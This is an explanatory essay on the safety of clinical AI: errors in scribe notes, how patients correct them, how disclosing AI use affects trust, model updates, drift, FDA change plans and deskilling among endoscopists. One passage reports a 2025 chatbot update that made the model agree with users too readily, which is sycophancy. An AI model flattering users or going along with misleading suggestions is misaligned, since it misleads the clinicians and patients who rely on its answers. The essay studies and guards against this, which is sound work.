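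Sicker patients were nearly twice as likely as healthier ones to report a serious mistake, which is encouraging because errors can do them the most harm. But patients who had not gone beyond high school were about 40% less likely to report one than college graduates. Their notes are unlikely to be that much more accurate, so they probably notice fewer mistakes or report fewer of those they notice. A hospital that relies on patients to catch errors by reading their notes online will protect some groups better than others.

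Patients who found a mistake did not always get it corrected. Some reported a quick correction, while others tried repeatedly or never heard back. *An Evaluation of AI-Generated Clinical Notes in the OpenNotes Era* adds that patients may fear being seen as difficult. A clinic that invites corrections needs a named person to respond to them by a set deadline.

### Errors in scribe notes, and who corrects them

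The OpenNotes survey predates the wide use of ambient scribes. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran the same 142 consultations, mostly recordings of real clinicians with actors and other existing test material, through three commercial scribes. An AI model searched the 565 resulting drafts for errors, then that model and another company's model each tried to refute every important error found. After this check, 31.3% of the drafts still contained at least one error.

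Many of these errors concerned allergies and medicines. Two of the products also recorded physical examinations in their notes of telephone consultations. In one call, the clinician said that an examination was impossible, but the draft note described the patient's rash as an examination finding. The patient would know that nobody had examined her, while a doctor reading the note later would have no reason to doubt it.

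The 31.3% figure depends on the standard used to judge the drafts. Under different standards, between 28% and 97% of a sample of the drafts contained an error. The scribes also had no access to a patient record, which hospitals often provide, and the rate falls to 24.8% when invented identities and dates are excluded. Fox and colleagues cite a study by a scribe maker that found invented content in 20% of physician-written notes, compared with 31% of AI notes for the same visits.

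Physicians' own ratings are milder. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026), 31 Californian physicians used an AI scribe for two months in 2024 and rated 356 of its drafts. They found omissions in 18%, invented information in 11.5%, and inaccurate or misattributed information in 9.3%. One draft listed a spouse's anxiety medicine as the patient's. In 5.3% of the drafts, the physician thought an error could cause serious harm if nobody corrected it. If the sample was typical, about 400 of the 7,545 drafts in the pilot contained such an error, and about 40 of these errors would have stayed in the record even if physicians had corrected nine in ten.

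Of the 960 drafts for which the scribe's maker supplied figures, physicians left 14.9% unedited. This does not prove carelessness, because they found nothing wrong with 68% of the drafts they rated. However, a doctor who has forgotten that a patient mentioned penicillin will not notice that the draft omits it, so the true rate of omissions may be higher than 18%.

Doctors differ widely in how much of an AI scribe's documentation they correct. In *Ambient AI in primary care*, a survey of 141 British general practitioners who use AI scribes, 41% said they corrected nearly all of it and 16% a tenth or less. More than a third reported more errors when several patients or carers were in the room. If Mrs Adler's daughter comes with her, the scribe may record the daughter's symptoms as Mrs Adler's.

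A physician's experience may also affect whether they catch errors. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* describes a draft that recorded a splint and a dressing nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians who worked from it removed the entry, and the least experienced left it in. This is a single error, but the patient could easily have spotted it.

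Hospitals can't rely on doctors' reports alone to learn about such errors. Dai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes*, examined feedback from a large US hospital system where 470 physicians had used an AI scribe for 50,123 visits. Only 55 of them wrote comments, and one physician wrote about a third of the 467 comments. Problems with medicine names, doses and instructions made up the largest group of safety comments. Other doctors may have corrected the same errors without reporting them, so a low number of reports does not show that a scribe is accurate. Corrections from patients would give hospitals a second source of information about these errors.

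Patients usually read a note after they get home, which is too late if the error concerns a drug they receive during the visit. Someone has to read the allergy entry aloud to Mrs Adler before her first dose.

### How disclosure changes trust

Patients generally say they want to know about AI when it matters to their care. In *Patient information needs for transparent and trustworthy cardiovascular artificial intelligence*, 28 of 42 participants considered it important to hear about every use, but some did not mind whether they were told about its use in scheduling. Participants in the focus-group study *Patient Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* wanted to be told before AI was used and to know whether it had found an abnormality. People interviewed for *Patients' experiences and attitudes toward the use of real-time artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy* asked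 for any information to be short. One said that mentioning AI would only make patients wonder whether the tube was bigger.

Telling people that a doctor uses AI can lower their trust in that doctor. In *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence* (Reis, Reis and Kunde, 2025), 1,276 US adults saw advertisements for fictitious family doctors. The researchers randomly varied whether the advertisements mentioned AI. Participants rated the doctor's trustworthiness at 3.88 out of 5 when the advertisement didn't mention AI, and at 3.62 when it said the doctor used AI for diagnosis. Their willingness to book an appointment fell from 3.61 to 3.16. Even mentioning AI for paperwork lowered both ratings.

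Seeing an advertisement is not much like having a consultation, and the effect was smaller in a more realistic setting. Cavalier, Goldstein and colleagues (2025), in *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages*, asked 1,455 members of a patient panel at Duke to rate replies to invented patients' messages. A human or an AI wrote each reply, which was then labelled as a human's, labelled as a computer's or left unlabelled, regardless of who wrote it. People preferred the AI's replies by 0.30 points on a five-point scale, but labelling a reply as a computer's reduced satisfaction by 0.09 points compared with no label. About 78% were still satisfied with replies labelled as a computer's, compared with 81% for unlabelled ones.

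When Cavalier and colleagues asked people which wording they liked best, a third chose "This message was written by Dr. T. with the support of automated tools." This wording sounds reassuring, but it does not mention AI or whether the doctor checked the facts. A hospital that picks the most popular wording may give patients nothing to question.

How the doctor uses AI also affects trust. In *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust*, Schaffernak, Cecil and colleagues (2026) asked people in Germany to imagine four eye consultations. In the first experiment, with 489 participants, trust in the decision averaged 5.28 out of 7 when the doctor used no AI, 5.37 when AI only highlighted features of the image, and 5.00 when AI suggested a diagnosis. People were about equally willing to follow the advice in all three cases.

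The second experiment, with 570 participants, varied when the doctor saw the AI's output. When the doctor looked at it together with the image, trust was 0.64 points lower with a suggested diagnosis than with highlighting. When the doctor formed a judgement first, the gap was only about 0.18 points and not significant. One participant wanted doctors not to "be primed by the AI's suggestion". The participants were about 25 years old on average, so Mrs Adler's generation might react differently.

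Similarly, in a US opinion poll of 524 adults reported in *Public Perceptions of AI in Medicine and Implications for Future Medical Education* (Kirchberger, 2026), 62.8% said they would most trust a doctor working without AI on a complex diagnosis. Another 26.7% chose a doctor who decides first and then consults AI, and only 7.8% chose one who consults AI before deciding.

Human-first order therefore has a second benefit, because a doctor who worked that way can truthfully tell the patient so. The loss of trust from disclosure looks small enough to accept, and it might even help if it prompts a patient to ask who checked the X-ray. However, these experiments measured attitudes and did not test whether anyone caught an error.

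### Forms that few people can read

Written consent forms are a poor model for such explanations. Su, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Informed Consent Disclosures and Minimum Requirements in AI Clinical Trials*, reviewed 114 publicly available consent documents from clinical trials involving AI. Of these, 58% did not mention the type of AI or its use, and 18.4% omitted risks entirely. These forms were for research, and patients in routine care may receive no form about AI.

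Only 16 documents (14%) were both short and readable enough. Short meant under 15,000 characters, or about ten minutes' reading. Readable meant a score below 13 on the SMOG index, which estimates the years of US schooling a reader needs:

SMOG = 1.043 × √(long words × 30 / sentences) + 3.13

A long word has three or more syllables. A text with about three long words per sentence scores about 13, which corresponds to the first year of college. This limit is lenient, but most forms failed at least one of the two tests. Forms for riskier trials were no easier to read. The index measures only how difficult the wording is, so a form can score well and still leave out a fact the patient needs.

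### What the doctor could tell Mrs Adler

A usable explanation covers what the AI contributed, what the clinician checked, how sure the clinician is, what the alternatives are, and what the patient should report. Mrs Adler's doctor could say:

"There's a patch on your X-ray. A computer program labelled it pneumonia, but no X-ray specialist has checked it yet. I've looked at the picture and examined you. Your ankles are swollen, so the patch could also be fluid from a weak heart. I'm not sure which it is, but a heart scan tonight should help us tell. I'd like to start an antibiotic now, in case it's an infection. You could wait for the scan instead, but an infection might get worse in the meantime. I'm holding back the extra fluids, because they could harm you if the problem is your heart. Call the nurse straight away if you find it harder to breathe, or if you get a rash or a tight throat."

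This takes less than a minute and scores about 8 on the SMOG index. It leaves out the LLM assistant and the sepsis alert because Mrs Adler could do little with that information, though the doctor can add a sentence about them where the law requires it.

Before choosing the antibiotic, the doctor reads out the part of the note that Mrs Adler can check: "I have your cough and your breathlessness, and nothing under allergies. What have I got wrong or left out?" The doctor has already allowed that something may be missing, so a polite patient does not have to contradict anyone. Mrs Adler describes her reaction to penicillin, and the doctor corrects the note before anyone consults the assistant again. The doctor then asks what else has changed lately, even if it seems unrelated, and learns about the chair.

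The last step is teach-back, in which the patient restates the plan in their own words. This can reveal misunderstandings that the doctor would miss if the patient only nodded. The doctor could ask, "I want to be sure I explained that clearly. What will you tell your daughter about tonight?" Suppose Mrs Adler replies that she has pneumonia and is waiting for a scan. She has mistaken a possibility for a fact and forgotten the warning signs, so the doctor explains both again and repeats the question.

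Teach-back tests whether the patient understood the plan, not whether the plan is right. If the doctor had confidently told Mrs Adler that she had pneumonia and needed a penicillin, she could have repeated it perfectly. The doctor catches the allergy by asking her what is wrong or missing. If she is too breathless to answer, her daughter may know about it.

### Fluent explanations and chatbot answers

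Software can now turn a clinical note into plain language, and patients like the results. In *Validation of an AI-powered mobile application for personalizing medical note explanations*, 54 participants compared original notes with AI explanations. They preferred the explanation in 70% of their ratings and answered 98.1% of factual questions about the scenarios correctly. These scores could be just as high if a note were wrong, because patients can like and understand a clear explanation of a false diagnosis. In Xu and colleagues' skin study, lay people given wrong advice did worst when it came with a written rationale, which suggests that explaining an error clearly could do harm.

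Ratings of clarity and satisfaction therefore can't show whether an explanation helps patients catch errors. A hospital could test this by giving volunteers invented notes with planted errors, such as a missing allergy or the wrong knee, and counting how many errors they report with and without the explanation.

Some patients arrive with an explanation from a chatbot. *Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)–Assisted Self-Diagnosis and the Patient-Physician Relationship* found that people who thought the AI and their doctor agreed tended to trust the doctor more. Disagreement was uncommon, and people rarely sided with the AI when it happened. Most asked the doctor to clarify, reconsidered the AI's answer in light of the doctor's explanation, or saw another doctor.

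Agreement may be the greater danger, because participants often treated it as independent confirmation. If Mrs Adler's daughter types "my mother has pneumonia" into a chatbot and asks about treatment, the chatbot will probably discuss pneumonia. It is repeating a label that the doctor got from the software and passed on to her, but she may now be less inclined to mention anything that doesn't fit.

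Doctors seem to respond fairly well when patients raise information from AI. In Kirchberger's survey, 58.2% of participants described a collaborative reaction, and only 8.4% a dismissive or defensive one. But all 524 participants were asked this question, and probably not all of them had had such a conversation, so the figures are weak evidence.

Orson Xu, who led the skin study, told Columbia DBMI that health chatbots should help patients arrive ready to discuss what they noticed, what they learned, what remains uncertain and what they want to ask. If a chatbot hasn't done this, the doctor can still ask about these things. For example, if the daughter says a chatbot diagnosed heart failure, the doctor could ask what she typed. If she answers "cough, breathless, sleeping in a chair", the doctor has learned a symptom that was missing from the note and can consider it whether or not the chatbot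 was right.

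## What happens when the tool changes or skills fade

People who use the same AI tool every day learn where it tends to fail. At Mrs Adler's hospital, for example, the emergency doctors may know to check for swollen ankles when the image reader displays "pneumonia". But a software update can make this knowledge wrong. The doctors' own skill may also fade if they come to rely on the software to find things for them.

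### How a more accurate tool can let more errors through

Suppose the old image reader is wrong in 10 of every 100 cases. The doctors know where it tends to fail and catch 8 of the errors, so 2 reach patients. The maker then releases a version that is wrong in only 6 cases, but in 4 of those it misses pneumonia hidden behind the heart, which the old version reliably found. The doctors have learned to trust the software there, so they catch none of the 4. They catch 80% of the other 2, which leaves an average of 0.4. About 4.4 errors per 100 cases now reach patients, more than twice as many as before, even though the software's accuracy has risen from 90% to 94%.

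| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 86 | 4 |
| Old version wrong | 8 | 2 |

The update corrects eight old errors, most of which the doctors were already catching, and adds four that nobody expects. The danger is greatest before the doctors learn the new pattern. If they learned it and caught 80% of the six errors that remain (two old and four new), only 1.2 would reach patients, and the update would be a clear improvement.

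Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, demonstrated this effect in an experiment. They hired online workers to play a game in which an AI called Marvin judged whether objects were defective. Players who accepted Marvin's answer gained 4 cents if it was right and lost 16 cents if it was wrong. They could instead ask for the correct answer, which earned them nothing. Marvin was right 80% of the time at first, so always accepting its answers would break even on average (0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 16 = 0). To make money, players had to learn which objects Marvin got wrong, such as blue squares.

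Halfway through the 150 rounds, the researchers raised Marvin's accuracy to 85%. For some players, the update only removed errors, so that Marvin might now fail only on small blue squares. These players earned more than they would have without an update. For others, Marvin began to fail on objects where they had learned to trust it. They did worse than players whose Marvin had stayed at 80%, because they had to learn its weaknesses again.

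The players had no way to judge an object themselves, whereas a doctor can look at the X-ray, so the game may exaggerate the harm. But the players also found out after every round whether Marvin had been right. An emergency doctor may never hear that a patient sent home with a clear X-ray had pneumonia, so they could take much longer to notice a new weakness in the tool.

Bansal and colleagues measure how well an update fits what users have learned with a compatibility score:

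compatibility = cases both versions get right / cases the old version got right

The image reader's compatibility score is 86/90, or 96%. Despite this high score, the harm still occurred because the doctors caught none of the new errors. The researchers found much lower scores when they trained models to predict which patients would die in hospital, first on 200 examples and then on 5,000. The larger training set improved both types of model they tried, but compatibility was only 40% for one and 76% for the other. Most commercial updates probably involve a smaller change in training data, so these scores may be unusually low.

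Developers can reduce the problem by adding a penalty for new errors during training:

training loss = ordinary loss + λ × (ordinary loss on cases the old version got right)

The loss measures the error that training tries to minimise, and λ sets how much extra weight new errors receive. Bansal and colleagues found that a moderate λ made updates more compatible and reduced accuracy only slightly, while a large λ could make the new model noticeably less accurate. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) extends the method by fitting updates to individual users, though the benefits varied widely between them. This could cause a new problem in a hospital, because a nurse and a doctor might get different outputs for the same patient.

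### Updates, silent changes and drift

A vendor update replaces the model, usually under a new version number. In October 2022, the health news site STAT reported that Epic had overhauled its sepsis model, in part by making it rely less on whether a clinician had already ordered antibiotics. Doctors who had learned to ignore alerts that followed their own orders would have had to reconsider that habit. STAT did not document any harm from the change. A hospital can detect the effects of such an update by running both versions on the same saved cases and examining every case where the answers differ.

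The model behind an LLM product can change while the product looks the same. In April 2025, OpenAI updated the GPT-4o model in ChatGPT, then began withdrawing the update three days later because the model agreed with users too readily. OpenAI acknowledged that its tests before release had not revealed the problem. This example comes from general use, not a clinic, but a doctor who typed in a suspected diagnosis that week might have received more agreement than the case justified.

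A hospital can detect unannounced changes by asking the product the same questions every week and comparing the answers. It should ask each question several times, because an LLM can answer differently even when nothing has changed. Some questions should include a misleading suggestion from the doctor, since a test of medical knowledge alone could miss that the model has become more likely to agree with its users. A contract can also require the maker to keep the model fixed between announced updates and to record the model's version with every output.

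Drift is a change in patients, equipment or practice that alters the accuracy of an unchanged model. One documented case occurred at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals Before and During the COVID-19 Pandemic*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) found that daily alerts from Epic's earlier sepsis model rose by 43% while the number of patients in hospital fell by 35%, so alerts per patient more than doubled. The University of Michigan's hospital turned its alerts off in April 2020. Some of the additional alerts may have been correct, because the remaining patients were sicker. The increase was therefore a reason to investigate, but it did not measure the model's error.

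Equipment can cause drift too. In *Impact of Different Mammography Systems on Artificial Intelligence Performance in Breast Cancer Screening*, De Vries, Colosimo and colleagues (2023) ran a commercial AI on past mammograms from a British screening service. After a software upgrade to the mammography machines changed the images, the share of women the same AI would have recalled for further tests roughly tripled.

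A hospital has to look at recent patients to detect drift. Rerunning old cases cannot reveal it, because an unchanged model will usually give the same answers to the same images. The hospital can count alerts and recalls every week for an early warning, and later compare the tool's outputs with confirmed diagnoses. Staff can also change how they use a tool that has not changed, so Strong and colleagues say that hospitals need to monitor shifts in clinicians' reliance, along with drift and misuse.

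### Change control plans in the United States

The FDA normally reviews a change that could significantly affect a medical device's safety or effectiveness before the maker releases it. Since AI makers may want to retrain their models often, Congress gave the FDA explicit authority in December 2022 to approve predetermined change control plans. The maker describes future changes in a plan submitted with its original application. If the FDA approves the plan and the maker follows it, the maker can release those changes without a new application.

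Under the FDA's guidance, a plan has three parts. The first describes the changes, such as retraining an image reader on films from a new type of scanner. The second sets out how the maker will develop, test and release them, including the results a new version must achieve. The third assesses the benefits and risks of the changes. The FDA finalized this guidance in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025, so makers can already use such plans.

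The guidance recommends that users be told in the labelling that the device has an authorised plan and that updates may change its performance, inputs or how people should use it. After an update, the maker should revise the labelling to describe what changed. These are recommendations, although the law lets the FDA require labelling, and notification if a device does not work as intended under its plan. The labelling may still reach only the hospital's IT department.

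A change control plan might not prevent the harm in the image-reader example. If the plan required only that each new version be at least as accurate as the last, a version that was right in 94 cases instead of 90 would pass. The FDA could address this by asking makers to report how many previously correct cases a new version gets wrong and what those cases have in common. Plans also don't cover drift, which happens without any change by the maker, or LLM products that fall outside device regulation.

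### Loss of skill in Polish endoscopists

The best-known evidence that clinicians lose skill after working with AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes growths called adenomas before they can become cancer. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. AI software draws a box around suspicious tissue on the screen.

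Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI software in late 2021. Each doctor had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and their average experience was nearly 28 years. After the introduction, the software was on or off on randomly assigned dates. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the introduction with those done without it in the three months after.

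| Period | Software | Examinations | Adenoma detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI arrived | None | 795 | 28.4% |
| After AI arrived | Off | 648 | 22.4% |
| After AI arrived | On | 734 | 25.3% |

The detection rate in colonoscopies done without AI fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), or about a fifth. The fall remained after adjustment for patients' age and sex. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated, focused and responsible when they work without it. They cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less during colonoscopy when AI was on.

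The study was observational and did not randomise patients to the periods before and after AI arrived. Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) quotes Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warning that factors other than AI might explain the result. Workload is one possibility. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, and the centres used the spare capacity to see patients from their waiting lists. Examinations in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. The doctors may have worked faster, but the researchers had no data on how long they spent looking. The waiting-list patients may also have been less likely to have adenomas, for reasons other than age and sex.

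The third row of the table makes such explanations harder to dismiss. Even with the software on, doctors found adenomas less often than they had before it was introduced. Two accounts fit the three figures equally well. The doctors may have lost skill and the software made up for only part of the loss, or something about the second period may have lowered detection on all days and the software helped a little.

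The two centres with the highest rates at the start had the largest falls, which could be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones. The number of advanced adenomas, which carry a higher risk of cancer, was about 6 per 100 examinations in both periods. This is mildly reassuring, but these adenomas were too rare for a firm conclusion.

Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter to the journal under the same title, accept the finding but interpret it as "skill reallocation". They argue that when a tool reliably takes over part of a task, clinicians practise that part less and attend to other things, such as exposing the whole bowel wall. They say this becomes unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills they need when the AI is missing or wrong. However, Budzyń and colleagues did not measure whether the doctors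 got better at anything else, so reallocation is as speculative an explanation as lost motivation. In their reply, they call their study hypothesis-generating and ask for rigorous trials.

### Later studies from Norway and Japan

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a prospective trial at three Norwegian clinics. Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. Seven had done between 100 and 1,000 colonoscopies before the trial, and six had done more. The table shows the share of examinations in which they found a polyp (a growth that may be an adenoma) at least 5 mm across.

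| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After removal of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group did significantly worse after the AI was removed than before it was introduced. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp were 7% lower after removal, with a confidence interval from 24% lower to 12% higher. The Polish estimate of 31% lower odds is outside that range. The two studies used different measures, but a lasting loss as large as the Polish one looks unlikely for these six doctors.

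This does not refute the Polish result, because the Polish doctors worked without AI on some days while still using it on others, whereas Pedersen and colleagues studied Norwegian doctors who had stopped using it altogether. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may disappear once the AI is gone. If so, the Polish study is more relevant to a hospital where the software fails for a day, and the Norwegian one to a hospital that gives it up.

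A three-year Japanese study was also broadly reassuring. *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) summarises its results for 53 doctors and 4,712 colonoscopies. In examinations without AI, doctors who started with detection rates of at least 25% continued to improve, while those who started lower showed no significant change. The study was not randomised, and doctors could have improved for other reasons over three years, which could hide a loss caused by AI.

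*Augmentation or erosion?* reasonably describes the Polish finding as a signal from a single before-and-after study, not a demonstrated effect. The Norwegian and Japanese results make a large, permanent loss of skill less likely, but they don't rule out that doctors who are used to AI perform worse on the occasional day without it.

### Never acquiring the skill

A doctor who learned to read X-rays before AI arrived can lose that skill and perhaps regain it with practice, but one who trained with the software's labels always on the screen may never have learned what fluid looks like without them. Researchers can't compare that second doctor's skill before and after AI, because the doctor has always worked with it. We can't learn anything about such doctors from the Polish study, whose participants had decades of experience.

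In the same set of letters as van de Sande and colleagues, Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov warn that trainees may learn to look for the AI's marks instead of polyps. They point out that current software does not alert doctors when they withdraw the camera too quickly or leave part of the bowel wall out of view. A trainee who follows every mark could therefore still examine the bowel badly.

The less experienced Norwegian doctors found more polyps while the AI was on, but their results, adjusted for differences between patients, then returned to roughly where they had started. The AI apparently helped them without teaching them much. They might have improved over the two years without the AI, so their flat results could hide some lost learning. Some also did very few examinations in the last phase. All had done at least 100 colonoscopies before using the AI, so the trial did not test people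 who learn with it from their first day.

*The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared doctors trained with AI and doctors trained conventionally, and found that those trained with AI later had better results. This is the opposite of what Levartovsky and Kopylov fear. But the study looked back at only six doctors, and differences in talent or teaching between so few people could easily account for the result. A convincing test would randomly assign more beginners to learn with or without AI, then assess them all without it.

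If skills fade or fail to develop, teams will catch fewer AI errors. In the earlier example of a care team, someone who noticed a disagreement had a 0.7 chance of resolving it correctly, and the team stopped about 24 of 100 wrong outputs. If that chance fell to 0.5, the team would stop about 17. Asking doctors to record a judgement before seeing the AI's would still reveal disagreements, but the doctors would be less able to tell which judgement was right.

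### Safeguards and the evidence for them

A notice saying only that an updated image reader's accuracy has risen from 90% to 94% would make doctors trust it more without telling them where to be careful. A better notice would read: "This version is less likely to mistake fluid for pneumonia. It can miss pneumonia behind the heart, which the previous version usually found." Makers can write such a notice only if they compare the two versions case by case. Microsoft's *Creating better AI partners*, an account of Bansal and colleagues' work, recommends that developers explain to users how a model has changed if they cannot prevent such new errors without losing too much accuracy.

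There is no direct evidence here that such notices work in hospitals, and in the prescribing experiment by Lyell and colleagues, a general warning was not enough. Even a specific notice has to reach most of the staff. Suppose doctors who read and remember it catch 80% of the four new errors and the others catch none. At least three-quarters of the doctors would then have to read and remember it to bring the number of errors reaching patients back down to two. Showing the notice beside the relevant output for the first few weeks would probably work better than emailing it.

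The mammography study gives good evidence that local tests can find problems. At the British service, the AI's standard threshold would have recalled 48% of women, and adjusting it to local data reduced this to 13%. After the machine upgrade, each software version needed its own threshold. A hospital should therefore re-test when its scanners change, as well as when the AI changes.

The test needs enough cases. If a new type of error occurs in 4% of patients, a random sample of 50 has a 13% chance of containing none. A sample of 300 would contain about 12 such errors, which may be enough for someone to notice what they have in common. Small hospitals could share this work, although a shared test would miss problems caused by one hospital's own equipment.

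**Practice without AI.** Both letters recommend regular periods with the AI switched off. Van de Sande and colleagues also want hospitals to measure performance with and without AI separately, since a good combined figure can hide fading skill. The measurement is easier to justify than the practice. The Polish doctors worked without AI in 47% of examinations after it was introduced, and their detection rate in those examinations still fell. If AI caused the fall, that much work without AI was not enough to prevent it. Deliberate practice with feedback might do more, but these studies did not test it.

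Switching off a helpful tool can also mean worse care for patients. Radiologists can avoid this by practising on old films with confirmed diagnoses, where they can also check their answers immediately. Colonoscopy is harder to practise this way, because a recording shows only what the original doctor pointed the camera at.

A hospital can show staff old cases with a deliberately wrong AI output and count how many they catch. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of automated decision aids*, tested a related idea with 24 people who ran a simulated industrial process. Those who had seen the automated aid fail during training checked its advice more thoroughly afterwards, though still not completely. This supports letting staff see a tool fail before they depend on it, but the study was small and did not involve medicine.

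Planted cases also provide figures faster than ordinary work, since an afternoon's training session can include 20 wrong outputs. After an update, the session should concentrate on the new version's errors. The cases must stay out of live patient records. Staff who know they are being tested may be more careful than usual, so the results are likely to look better than their everyday performance.

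Hospitals need a plan for days when an AI tool is down. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disrupted computers around the world, including at many US hospitals. An AI tool can fail in the same way, or a hospital may have to switch it off because of drift, as the University of Michigan's hospital did. Staff then have to work without a tool they are used to, as the Polish doctors did when their detection rate was lower.

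There may also be too few staff to work without the tool. In Sweden's MASAI trial, AI reduced the work of reading mammograms by 44%. If a screening service cut its reading staff in proportion, the remaining readers could handle only about 56 of every 100 usual readings on a day without AI. The plan for working without the tool should therefore state which patients can wait, who provides extra help and how staff will know that the tool is off. Hospitals can rehearse the plan by switching the tool off on a quiet day with extra staff present, then comparing what staff miss that day with what they miss on an ordinary day.
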